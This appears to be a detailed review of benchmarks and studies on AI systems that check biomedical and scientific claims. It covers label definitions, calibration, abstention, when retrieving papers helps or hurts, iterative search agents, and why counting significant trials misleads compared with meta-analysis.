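The two Peruvian trials of Dukoral would get opposite labels in a test like PubMedQA, "yes" for the paper on military recruits and "no" for the first stage of the Lima trial. A system that gave both answers would score 100% on them, but that score wouldn't establish whether two doses work.

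Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* They took 718 claims from five databases in which specialists record what their field currently accepts. For a subset of 406 claims about how proteins and other molecules interact, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, the one abstract that experts had cited for the claim. Its verdict matched the specialists' view 60.3% of the time, compared with 54.7% for answering "supported" to every claim. Agreement fell to 52.2% when the model was instead given five abstracts from a simple search.

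Their own agent, ProClaim, searches several times and stores each relevant finding with its source and whether it supports the claim. It matched the specialists on 78% of the claims from one of the two databases behind this subset and 80% from the other. The same model ran the agent and read the single abstract, so the difference between the two methods isn't due to a weaker model. The claims concern molecules, not treatments, so the gap may be larger or smaller in medicine.

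A high score on PubMedQA or SciFact therefore shows that a system can read an abstract, which is necessary. But it is weak evidence that the system can find other papers on the same question, detect disagreements among them, or identify which are reliable.

### Tests that draw on more than one paper

The questions in BioASQ, an annual competition, are closer to real ones. Biomedical experts write them and choose the papers that answer them, on average three to five per question in the 2026 test. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the organisers supplied the experts' papers and passages, the best system had a perfect macro-F1 of 1.000 on yes/no questions in all four rounds. When systems had to find their own evidence, the best scores were between 0.935 and 1.000.

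These scores are less impressive than they look because the four rounds contained only 17, 21, 11 and 16 yes/no questions. A system that is right nine times out of ten has about a one in three chance of a perfect score on 11 questions, and 112 systems entered the phase with supplied evidence. In the 11-question round, *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) reports a score of 0.8952, the result of a single wrong answer. One mistake lowers the score by about ten points partly because BioASQ averages separate F1 scores for "yes" and "no", as *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (2026) explains, and the rarer answer had only three or four questions. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), from another competing team, calls the yes/no score a poor way to tell systems apart because nearly everyone finishes close to the median.

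The yes/no scores also barely fell when systems had to do their own searches, although the searches were weak. The best score for finding the experts' documents was between 0.21 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some systems probably answered from memory or found other papers that answered the question. BioASQ's yes/no questions have no third label, so every question has a definite answer and a system never gains by not committing to one.

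A smaller BioASQ track, Synergy, deals with unsettled topics. Experts ask questions without knowing whether an answer exists yet, and mark each one "answer ready" once the systems have found enough evidence. In 2026, none of the 63 questions was ready in the first round, and 42 of 66 were ready in the second. The organisers scored answers only to the ready questions, so they did not test whether a system could identify the other 24 as not ready, as a "not enough information" verdict requires.

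PUBHEALTH and HealthFC draw on fact-checks written for the public. PUBHEALTH includes claims that medical research can't settle, such as one in Deka and Singh's sample that blames a train crash involving members of the US Congress on a "Deep State" plot. When Deka and Singh compared the best model of each type, the top macro-F1 on PUBHEALTH was 0.51, from a classifier that saw only the claim. The top score on HealthFC was 0.56, but that figure is rough because they tested only 73 HealthFC claims.

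*MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) comes closest to testing whether answers match what the whole literature shows. Its 2,786 questions come from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2018 to 2023. GPT-3.5 turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of the three labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the questions and found that 94% of the questions and 92% of the labels were correct. The most common labelling error was using "not enough information" where the label should have been "refuted" but the evidence was weak.

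Six models answered the questions without being given any evidence, so the test measured what they remembered. The best, Mixtral, was 62.0% accurate with a macro-F1 of 0.35. But 2,057 of the questions, or 74%, are labeled "not enough information", so always giving that answer would have beaten every model on accuracy. That strategy's macro-F1 would have been 0.28, the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4 answered "supported" 1,835 times, although only 543 questions have that label, and it almost never answered "refuted".

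These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, but the distribution of labels will not change much. The most common conclusion among Cochrane reviewers is that the question can't yet be answered. A test in which most claims are true or false therefore rarely tests a system on the verdict it would need most often.

A review's conclusion can also change when the review is updated. For one MedREQAL question, the 2016 edition of the review found too little evidence, but the 2023 edition supported the treatment. A model that relied on the 2016 edition would be marked wrong for an answer that was once correct. MedEvidence, the Cochrane-based test with five possible answers, gives models the underlying studies, so it depends less on memory.

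### What the third label means

"Supported" and "refuted" each have roughly the same meaning across most test sets, but the meaning of the third label varies. In PubMedQA, "maybe" means that a study addressed the question but had mixed or inconclusive results. In SciFact, "not enough information" means that no sentence in the abstract settles the claim, perhaps because the abstract is about something else. HealthFC uses the label both when there is no evidence and when the evidence conflicts. OpenFC was also tested on sets with four labels, which separate "conflicting evidence" from "not enough information".

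| Test set or system | No study addresses the claim | The evidence is conflicting or inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Cannot arise | Maybe |
| SciFact | Not enough information | No separate label |
| BioASQ yes/no questions | No label | No label |
| HealthFC | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Sets with four labels | Not enough information | Conflicting evidence |
| ProClaim | Refuted | Uncertain |

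ProClaim's entry in the first column is unusual because Ai and colleagues instruct their system to answer "refuted" both when the evidence contradicts the claim and when a thorough search finds nothing to back it. They reason that a claim needs support before it is accepted, much as researchers running a statistical test keep the assumption of no effect until the data give grounds to reject it. Under this rule, "refuted" means that nobody has good reason to accept the claim yet, not that the claim is false.

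That rule is sensible for the databases they worked with, where curators delete interactions that have no support, but it would be risky in medicine. A system that followed it and accepted only trials as evidence would return "refuted" for the claim that the cholera vaccine Euvichol is protective, because the Cochrane reviewers found no trial of its protection. A reader could not tell from that verdict whether the vaccine had failed in a trial or had never been tested in one.

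The rule also relies on the system to judge whether its search was thorough. When Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract or five, it answered "refuted" too often because it treated a lack of support in those few papers as a reason to reject the claim. After a poor search, the system would confidently give a wrong verdict, where the more usual definition would have led it to answer "not enough information".

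Researchers who merge several test sets have to fit these meanings into a single label, and some items get odd labels. Deka and Singh showed their models a worked example with the claim that French lay people and health professionals uniformly agree on whether a doctor may break confidentiality to protect a patient's wife from a sexually transmitted disease. The study found marked disagreement between the groups, as stated in the worked reasoning, but the label is "unaddressed", on the grounds that the study concerns ethical attitudes and not clinical outcomes. Most readers would say the study contradicts the claim. PUBHEALTH has four labels (true, false, mixture and unproven), so any three-label version must merge or drop at least one of them.

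The same problem affects scoring methods that split a long answer into single facts and check each one. Jung and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which could mark a fact "supported", "contradicted" or "not supported". "Not supported" means only that the reference text doesn't back the fact.

### Calibration

A system can also state how sure it is. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated probability, usually ten, and calculate:

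expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average stated probability − share correct|

A perfectly calibrated system has a calibration error of 0. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked GPT-6 Sol to give a probability for each option on PubMedQA. It gave the options it chose an average probability of 92.3%, but only 78.2% of them were right, and its calibration error was 0.141. Jev, whose developer trained it to give accurate probabilities, also scored 0.141 on PubMedQA.

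On a set of medical exam questions, Jev's error was 0.063 and GPT-6 Sol's was 0.146. GPT-6 Sol was right only 41% of the time when it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

Good calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful. A system that got about 78% of PubMedQA questions right and attached "78%" to every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Wrong answers need lower probabilities than right ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the probabilities don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 if every right answer has a higher probability than every wrong one. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.73 on PubMedQA.

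### Abstention

If the ranking is good enough, a system can answer only the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accuracy is measured on those questions alone. With a threshold of 0.9, GPT-6 Sol would answer 74.2% of the PubMedQA questions and get 86.0% of them right, so about one in seven of its confident answers would still be wrong. By a simple calculation, it was right on about 56% of the questions below the threshold, so the threshold does pick out the weaker answers.

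A system can also abstain by choosing a label such as "I don't know", but models rarely do this unprompted. The exam set included 162 questions that had no valid answer, 100 of them about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 8.6% of the 162, and Jev for 10.5%. In an earlier study that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.7% to between 44% and 52% when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable. A low score on "not enough information" may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

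Many scoring rules discourage abstention. Ai and colleagues label every claim in their test "supported" or "refuted", and they count "uncertain" as disagreeing with the label. On 85 claims about atomic nuclei, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search abstained 95% of the time and scored 5%. Abstaining was reasonable for claims it couldn't look up, but picking verdicts at random scored 34%.

Counting abstentions as disagreements can also reverse a ranking. On the claims about protein interactions, a literature-search system called OpenScholar agreed with the specialists on 36% and abstained on 58%, while a fact-checking agent called FIRE agreed on 75% and abstained on 6%. Of the claims each system answered, OpenScholar agreed with the specialists on about 86% and FIRE on about 80%. A doctor who can look up the remaining claims might therefore prefer OpenScholar, but someone who needs an answer every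 time would not. Readers can calculate the rates for answered claims because Ai and colleagues published abstention rates alongside agreement.

Few studies allow such a comparison. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 studies of health-care systems that retrieve documents. Only 30% scored the search step separately from the final answer, 29% included a formal safety evaluation, and 89% tested the system only offline, away from clinical work. The reviewers did not set out to count studies that measured calibration or abstention. Deka and Singh measured calibration, but only for their classifiers. They had not stored the probabilities behind their language models' answers, so they used disagreement between models as a rough substitute.

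## Does retrieving papers make the verdict more accurate?

Language models retain a lot of medical knowledge from training, so retrieval improves accuracy only if the same model gives more correct verdicts with the papers than without them. Estimates of the gain vary widely. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.35, which would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 67%, for example. Other researchers have found no gain, or a loss. Much of the disagreement comes from which claims they tested, because retrieval improves the answers to some kinds of claims and worsens others.

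### One test, five sources of claims

Deka and Singh published one of the more thorough comparisons in August 2026. Their dataset, CARE-XAI, combines PubMedQA, SciFact, HealthVer, PUBHEALTH and HealthFC. Of its 1,752 test claims, 974 come from PUBHEALTH and 510 from HealthVer, so most are from the news or the web. Deka and Singh searched PubMed for every claim and saved the results, so every system read the same abstracts and none had the advantage of better search results.

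They compared four types of system. Base language models saw only the claim and wrote a verdict, a passage of evidence and an explanation. Language models with retrieval did the same after reading abstracts from the cache. Fine-tuned language models had extra training on 14,254 other claims and their evidence, but saw only the claim when tested. Classifiers gave only a verdict.

| Family | Test runs | Average macro-F1 | Best macro-F1 |
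|---|---|---|---|
| Base language models | 44 | 0.394 | 0.450 |
| Language models with retrieval | 43 | 0.385 | 0.431 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 13 | 0.447 | 0.483 |
| Classifiers, claim only | 9 | 0.547 | 0.560 |

Retrieval lowered the average macro-F1 slightly but raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 42.3%. The first two rows also don't contain exactly the same models and prompts. With matched prompts, Qwen3.5-27B did worse with retrieval in three of four cases and barely better in the fourth. When Deka and Singh removed 591 test claims that overlapped with the training evidence, the models with retrieval moved just ahead of the base models, 0.361 to 0.356. Retrieval made no clear difference on this mix of claims.

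### Gold evidence and retrieved abstracts

A poor result with retrieval could mean that the search found the wrong papers or that the models can't use the right ones. To tell these causes apart, Deka and Singh gave language models and classifiers three inputs and asked only for a label. The third input was the gold evidence behind the correct label.

| Input | Language models (macro-F1) | Classifiers (macro-F1) |
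|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| Claim and retrieved abstracts | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| Claim and gold evidence | 0.648 | 0.692 |

Given only the claim, the language models scored barely above the roughly 0.32 that picking labels at random would score on this test. Gold evidence nearly doubled their score, which shows that they can use good evidence. The retrieved abstracts gave them about 4% of that improvement and made the classifiers much worse.

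For PUBHEALTH, however, the gold evidence is the journalists' own article, which may explain at length why a claim is false. No PubMed search could return that article, so part of the gap between the second and third rows would remain even with a perfect search.

The search placed the known source paper in its top ten for only 22% of claims (about 107 of 477), and 94 of those claims came from PubMedQA. Outside PubMedQA, it found the source paper for about 13 of 372 claims. It found none for the 90 SciFact claims, which is odd because Saglain's model-written queries found the paired paper for about 20% of SciFact claims. The dataset may identify some papers by numbers that aren't PubMed's, in which case the true rate is higher than 22%.

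### How much of the benefit does retrieval recover?

Missing the source paper need not matter if another paper answers the question. Deka and Singh therefore devised a measure of the effect on the verdict itself, called Bio-GRACE (Biomedical Gold-Reference Assessment of Contextual Evidence). It uses the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label:

recovery = (probability with retrieved text − probability from claim alone) / (probability with gold evidence − probability from claim alone)

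Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 from the claim alone and 0.80 with gold evidence, a gain of 0.40. If retrieved abstracts lower the probability to 0.30, the recovery is −0.10 / 0.40 = −0.25. If they raise it to 0.70, the recovery is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A recovery of 1 means that retrieval was as useful as gold evidence, and a negative recovery means that the system would have done better without searching.

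The average covers only the cases where gold evidence raises the probability, about two-thirds of the total. Deka and Singh also limit each score to between −1 and 1. Without the limit, a claim on which gold evidence adds 0.02 and retrieval subtracts 0.30 would score −15 and dominate the average.

The average recovery was negative for all three types of classifier, at −0.11, −0.15 and −0.20, but it differed greatly by source:

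| Source | Test claims | Recovery | Classifiers: wrong verdicts corrected | Classifiers: right verdicts spoiled | Language models: macro-F1 without and with abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.68 | 29% of claims | 6% of claims | 0.12 → 0.50 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.44 | 21% | 11% | 0.29 → 0.49 |
| HealthVer | 510 | −0.03 | 16% | 28% | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| HealthFC | 73 | −0.22 | 22% | 39% | 0.34 → 0.47 |
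| PUBHEALTH | 974 | −0.38 | 11% | 31% | 0.26 → 0.22 |

On HealthFC, retrieval made many of the classifiers' verdicts wrong but helped the language models, perhaps because a language model can ignore an irrelevant abstract. With only 73 claims, the difference could also be due to chance. Either way, the recovery score depends on both the abstracts and the model that reads them.

### Why research claims gain and public-health claims lose

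Since PubMedQA's questions are mostly the titles of papers, a search easily finds the paper behind each one. The standard test hides the abstract's conclusion, but the abstract on PubMed normally includes it, so a system that finds the paper can often read the answer. The gain from retrieval on PubMedQA therefore shows that the system can look up a published answer, and is probably larger than a user with a new question would see.

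The gain on SciFact is more encouraging if the search missed the source papers, because the gain would then have come from other papers on the same subject.

Many PUBHEALTH claims concern events, products or politicians, and no research paper addresses them. The search returned nothing for 22% of these claims. For the rest, it often returned abstracts on related subjects, and the models were instructed to prefer retrieved evidence to their own knowledge whenever it was sufficient. One model correctly rejected the "Deep State" claim about the train crash, then changed its verdict to "not enough information" after reading the abstracts. The new verdict fairly describes what PubMed contains on the subject, but the dataset labels the claim "refuted".

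Abstracts on the right subject can also mislead. On a HealthVer claim about high blood pressure, weak immunity and COVID-19, the same model changed its verdict from the correct "not enough information" to "supported".

### Distraction during reading

Kim and colleagues looked for the same problem in longer answers. In their November 2025 study, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 patient questions and 100 questions in the style of a medical licensing exam, with and without 16 retrieved passages. Medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages, references and answers.

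With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop is only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual, so the study is stronger evidence that retrieval didn't help than that it made the answers worse.

The experts also checked whether each answer contained the facts a good answer needed. When a retrieved passage contained a fact and Llama cited the passage, retrieval raised the share of such facts that its answers included from 51% to 57%. When no passage contained the fact, the share fell from 51% to 45%, as Llama left out things it would otherwise have said from memory. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

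Some errors are easy to trace to the retrieved text. GPT-4o at first called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal, then changed its answer after reading a passage that gave an upper limit of 25 in a different context. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* also attributes much of the problem to how models read the retrieved text. It tested models on 100 PubMedQA questions for which another language model had judged that the retrieved text contained the answer. Adding text found by keyword search raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 41% to 66% but lowered that of Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size, from 38% to 35%. Mixing 20 unrelated documents into the text cut Llama's accuracy to 26%, well below its score with no documents.

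These results fit with the large benefit from gold evidence in CARE-XAI. Gold evidence contains only relevant text, whereas a search returns a few useful passages among many useless ones. Removing the useless ones should help, and Kim and colleagues tested this. They trained a small model on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages, and they had the system write a draft answer and use it as the search query. The new queries raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

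| Exam set | Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval | Best gain for Llama | Best gain for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | +12.0 points | +3.4 points |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | +8.2 points | +6.6 points |
| MedQA | 67.2% | +9.0 points | None |

Each gain comes from whichever of several numbers of passages worked best, so a system that had to choose the number in advance would do somewhat worse. GPT-4o already answered 92% of the MedQA questions correctly without retrieval, which left little to gain.

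All the models in these two studies are from 2024. Newer models may be harder to distract, but Deka and Singh's models were much newer and also lost accuracy on public-health claims.

### Questions from Cochrane reviews

Fact-checks and exam questions don't closely resemble the questions a doctor might ask about a treatment. Wang and Chen (2025) created more similar questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* by having GPT-4o turn the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews into questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "no evidence". They checked 100 of the questions by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the review.

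Without any papers, GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, answered 60.3%. Since 60.6% of the questions have the answer "yes", GPT-4o-mini did no better than a program that always says yes. GPT-5 did worst on questions whose answer is "no evidence", recognising 37% of them.

Only 12% of the questions have the label "no evidence". In MedREQAL, also built from Cochrane reviews, 74% have the equivalent label. The two datasets cover different years, and different models wrote their questions, but a gap that wide suggests the labels depend heavily on how the model phrases the question and reads the conclusion.

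The models also answered questions about guidelines. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 94% of those about the American Heart Association's recommendations, and its errors were concentrated among recommendations with weak evidence. It correctly answered 56% of the questions drawn from ordinary guideline text, and only 32% of those whose answer was "no". It often missed phrases such as "provides no added benefit".

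Models were more accurate on reviews that other papers had cited more often. GPT-5 scored 59% on reviews with fewer than 10 citations and 79% on those with more than 100, while GPT-4o-mini rose from about 50% to nearly 80%. The age of the review doesn't seem to explain this, since accuracy was roughly flat across publication years. The likely reason is that famous findings appear many times in the training data and obscure ones rarely do. Retrieval should then help most on obscure questions, although Wang and Chen did not report its effect by citation count.

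One study reported that retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy from 67.8% to 75.2%, but its calculation is too favourable because it assumes that abstracts never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers gave GPT-5 three PubMed abstracts, never including the review itself, on 500 questions it had previously got wrong. It got 23% of them right. They then added 23% of the 32.2% wrong answers, or 7.4 points, to the original score. If the abstracts also turned 7.4% of all answers from right to wrong, the gain would disappear. In Deka and Singh's test, abstracts did this to between 6% and 39% of the classifiers' verdicts, depending on the source.

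GPT-5 also got 10% of the 500 questions right with only a random abstract as context, so some of the 23% came from having a second try. With the review's own abstract it got 79% right, but the label came from that abstract, so the 79% measures reading comprehension.

### Searching more than once

In all these experiments, the system retrieved papers once and then answered. Ai and colleagues tested whether an agent does better if it builds up its knowledge over several searches. The claims in their test came from molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy, not medicine.

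The ProClaim agent uses a small model to extract the relevant facts from each paper and keeps them in a file separate from the text the main model is using. The agent reads this file before it writes the next query. A separate judge scores whether the evidence is sufficient, and the agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

On the 406 claims about how molecules interact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the specialists on about 55% from memory. The single search described earlier did not improve on this, at 52%, but ProClaim raised agreement by more than 20 points. Some methods gained more on the other three databases, but Ai and colleagues had removed from those the claims that a model could answer correctly from memory, which makes any retrieval method look better.

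They then tried to find out which part of the design helps, using 200 claims and the same underlying model throughout:

| What the model worked from | Agreement with specialists |
|---|---|
| Abstracts of the papers ProClaim found | 65% |
| Full text of those papers, where available | 70% |
| Facts extracted from those papers | 77% |
| A simpler agent's own searches, with the papers left in its input | 60% |
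| The same simpler agent, with extracted facts | 63% |

The model did better with a short list of facts from the papers than with the papers themselves, which is consistent with irrelevant text being the problem. The simpler agent had the same search tools and still did worse with extracted facts, so the file and the judge seem to matter too. Replacing the judge with an instruction to use all four rounds reduced agreement from 77% to 65%.

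ProClaim's design isn't essential to good results. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents given the same paper-search tools, agreed with the specialists on 68% of all 718 claims, compared with 73% for ProClaim.

Repeated searching has also helped on medical questions. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that one model averaged 72.8% across three exam sets and PubMedQA without retrieval, 76.1% after a single round and 78.6% when it could search repeatedly. It improved on all four sets, though each figure comes from a single run. Textbooks suit exam questions, as PubMed suits claims about research, and *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that searching textbooks helped on licensing-exam questions. The best method combined rewritten queries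 with reranking.

### Can a system search only when it needs to?

Retrieval can help on some claims and hurt on others, so using it selectively may improve accuracy. Deka and Singh estimated the benefit by using retrieved abstracts for PubMedQA and SciFact, where retrieval had improved results, and the claim alone for the other three sources. This raised the classifiers' macro-F1 from 0.547 to 0.567 and the language models' from 0.331 to 0.381.

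These gains are small because the two sources supply only 195 of the 1,752 claims. They are also optimistic estimates, since Deka and Singh chose the sources using the same test claims they then scored. Real questions aren't labeled by dataset, so a working system would have to determine whether a research paper could answer them.

Another approach is to have the model answer from memory first, and have the system search only if the model seems unsure. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, on 500 questions from each of three exam sets. The study measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. An AUROC of 0.5 in the last column means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

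| Exam set | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval every time | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, standard licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Confidence was informative on the easier questions, where retrieval made little difference, but not on the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most. Even when She and colleagues chose the confidence threshold after seeing the results, searching every time worked best for the specialist questions. Four other measures of uncertainty did no better, and none of the statistical corrections the team tried produced a useful signal.

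She and colleagues also asked five much larger models to rate their own confidence on 200 questions from each set. On the specialist questions, the AUROC of these ratings ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which tended to give higher ratings when it was wrong, to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus. They didn't report how much retrieval helped these five models, so searching every time may not be best for them. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of the specialist questions without searching.

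A system's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when it should search, at least on hard medical questions. Sorting claims by type is more promising, because claims about treatment effects are easy to tell apart from claims about train crashes, but none of these studies tested such a sorter on new claims. For a system that handles only treatment questions, the better-supported approach is to search every time, discard irrelevant passages and search again if there is too little evidence.

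Retrieval is most likely to improve accuracy on claims that a published study addresses directly and that a model is unlikely to remember. One example is the claim that one dose of oral cholera vaccine protects a two-year-old, since a model may never have learned the Dhaka trial's result for young children. Retrieval can help much less with a well-known claim, such as that the vaccine protects people in general, because a good model will probably get it right without searching.

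## What happens when the studies disagree?

After finding the right papers, a system still has to combine them, and papers on the same question often reach different conclusions. For example, one Peruvian trial of the cholera vaccine Dukoral suggested that two doses work, while another suggested that they don't. Some disagreements are real, but others arise only from how a reader or a program interprets each result.

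### Five trials with no significant result

Suppose five teams each test the same drug against a placebo, with 5,000 people in each group. In every trial, 69 people on the drug and 88 on the placebo fall ill. The risk ratio is 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.07. Since the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the result is not statistically significant, and each abstract would probably report "no significant difference".

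Vote counting means answering a question by comparing the number of studies that support "yes" with the number that support "no". If none of five trials is statistically significant, a system that counts significant trials answers "no".

A meta-analysis pools the estimates. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose standard error (a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance) depends mainly on the number of people who fell ill:

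standard error ≈ √(1/69 + 1/88) ≈ 0.16

Pooling five identical trials divides the standard error by √5, which gives about 0.07. The estimate is still 0.78, but the interval narrows to 0.68–0.90. It no longer includes 1, so the answer is "yes".

These trials agree, since all five found fewer cases on the drug. The count goes wrong because it records only whether each result was statistically significant, not the direction of the effect.

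Polzak and colleagues give an example in their paper on MedEvidence, the test built from Cochrane reviews. Three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival on its own. When the Cochrane reviewers pooled them, continuous compressions raised survival by 21% (risk ratio 1.21, interval 1.01 to 1.46). A language model that read the same three trials noted the similar survival rates and answered "no difference". The pooled result is barely significant, so a little more data could have changed it, but "no difference" is a poor description of an interval that extends to a 46% improvement.

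### Why more small trials make counting worse

Real trials of the same drug would not give identical results. If the true risk ratio is 0.78, each of these trials has about a 34% chance of a significant result, so a set of five would include both significant and non-significant results 87% of the time. The literature would look divided even though every trial had measured the same effect in the same way.

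A count of significant trials also becomes less accurate as trials accumulate:

| Number of trials | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 93% |
| 15 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 25 | 5% | Over 99% |

As the number of trials grows, the share that reach significance settles near 34%, so a majority of significant results becomes less likely. Adding trials makes a majority more likely only if each trial has a better than even chance of reaching significance, which in this example would take about 8,000 people per group.

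### What reviewers do when they can't pool

In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's methods handbook for its reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". Cochrane also rejects counts based on a reviewer's subjective rules.

However, reviewers can't always run a meta-analysis. According to Cochrane's training slides, some studies report an estimate without a measure of its precision, and others report only the direction of the effect or a P value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. Studies may also measure the same outcome on different scales.

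For these cases the handbook accepts some simpler methods. They give the following results for the five trials:

| Method | What it needs from each trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting significant trials (not accepted) | Whether the result is significant | 0 of 5 |
| Counting directions | Whether the estimate favours the drug | 5 of 5 favour it (P = 0.06) |
| Combining P values | The P value and the direction | P = 0.0005 |
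| Summarizing estimates | The estimate | Median risk ratio 0.78, no interval |
| Meta-analysis | The estimate and its precision | Risk ratio 0.78 (0.68 to 0.90) |

Counting how many trials favour each side is also a form of vote counting, but it doesn't penalize small trials in the same way. If the drug had no effect, each trial would be equally likely to favour either side, so the chance of all five agreeing would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6%. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, but six trials out of six would meet it. The method doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it gives a trial of 50 people as much weight as one of 5,000.

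One question in MedEvidence shows the value of combining P values. Two trials tested whether donepezil, a dementia drug, improves thinking in people with multiple sclerosis, as judged by their clinicians. The first found an improvement (P = 0.036). The second, larger trial also favoured the drug, but not significantly (P = 0.097). The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 called the results conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". But two results in the same direction are stronger evidence together than either is alone, and combining these P values with equal weight gives about 0.008. The reviewers' meta-analysis also found a significant improvement.

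### When pooling misleads

Pooling works best when every trial estimates the same effect. When the true effect varies between trials, which statisticians call heterogeneity, the pooled average may not match the effect in any of them.

Two trials in the Cochrane review of cholera vaccines found clearly different levels of protection from two doses of Shanchol over two years. In the review's analysis, the risk ratio was 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) in the Kolkata trial and 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) in the Dhaka trial. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. I², which estimates the share of variation between trials that goes beyond chance, was 95%.

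If the trials measured one common effect, each would get this weight:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

This method gives a pooled risk ratio of 0.32 with an interval from 0.27 to 0.38, which is far too precise for two trials that differ so much. The reviewers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from place to place. It adds an estimate of that variation, called τ² (tau squared), to each trial's own uncertainty:

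weight = 1 / ((standard error)² + τ²)

With τ² at 0.33, the two trials get almost equal weight, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.36, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. This average still lies outside both trials' intervals, so it doesn't describe the effect in either city. The model implies that the true risk ratio in a new city could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 1.1, but two trials are too few to estimate τ² well.

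The vaccine reduced cholera in both cities, so a yes/no verdict still holds, but claims about how well it works, or whether it works in a particular group, may not. The results may differ partly because the Dhaka trial had no placebo and people moved between districts there. When a vaccine's effect depends on age, as this one's does, reviewers should report a separate answer for each age group.

The other problem is a bias that most of the trials share. Cochrane's older handbook defines bias as a systematic error that can push an estimate up or down. Pooling the trials tends to cancel out chance errors, but not errors that all go in the same direction.

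Suppose a drug does nothing, but patients know when they are taking it and so report 15% fewer symptoms. A single trial with the precision of the earlier ones would find a risk ratio around 0.85, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.16. Pooling five trials would narrow the interval to between 0.74 and 0.98, and pooling 20 would narrow it to between 0.79 and 0.91. The meta-analysis would show a statistically significant benefit that doesn't exist, while counting the significant trials would probably give the right answer by accident. This is why reviewers lower the GRADE certainty rating for bias.

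### The Consensus Meter

The best-known product that counts studies is the Consensus Meter, from the search engine Consensus. When a user types a yes/no question, such as "Does caffeine improve memory?", it shows the share of papers that answer yes, possibly, mixed or no. The meter needs at least five relevant papers, according to Oregon State University Libraries. Clarkson University's July 2026 guide, *Consensus Tips 1*, still describes the same four categories.

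Consensus searches about 200 million papers with a mix of keyword and embedding search, according to *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* by Aaron Tay (2025), a librarian at Singapore Management University. It then reranks the top 1,500 by how well they match the question and by citation count, recency and journal reputation. The quick mode summarizes up to 10 papers, the Pro mode up to 20 and the Deep mode up to 50. In one Deep search, the system found 1,047 records, narrowed them to 573 eligible papers and kept the top 50.

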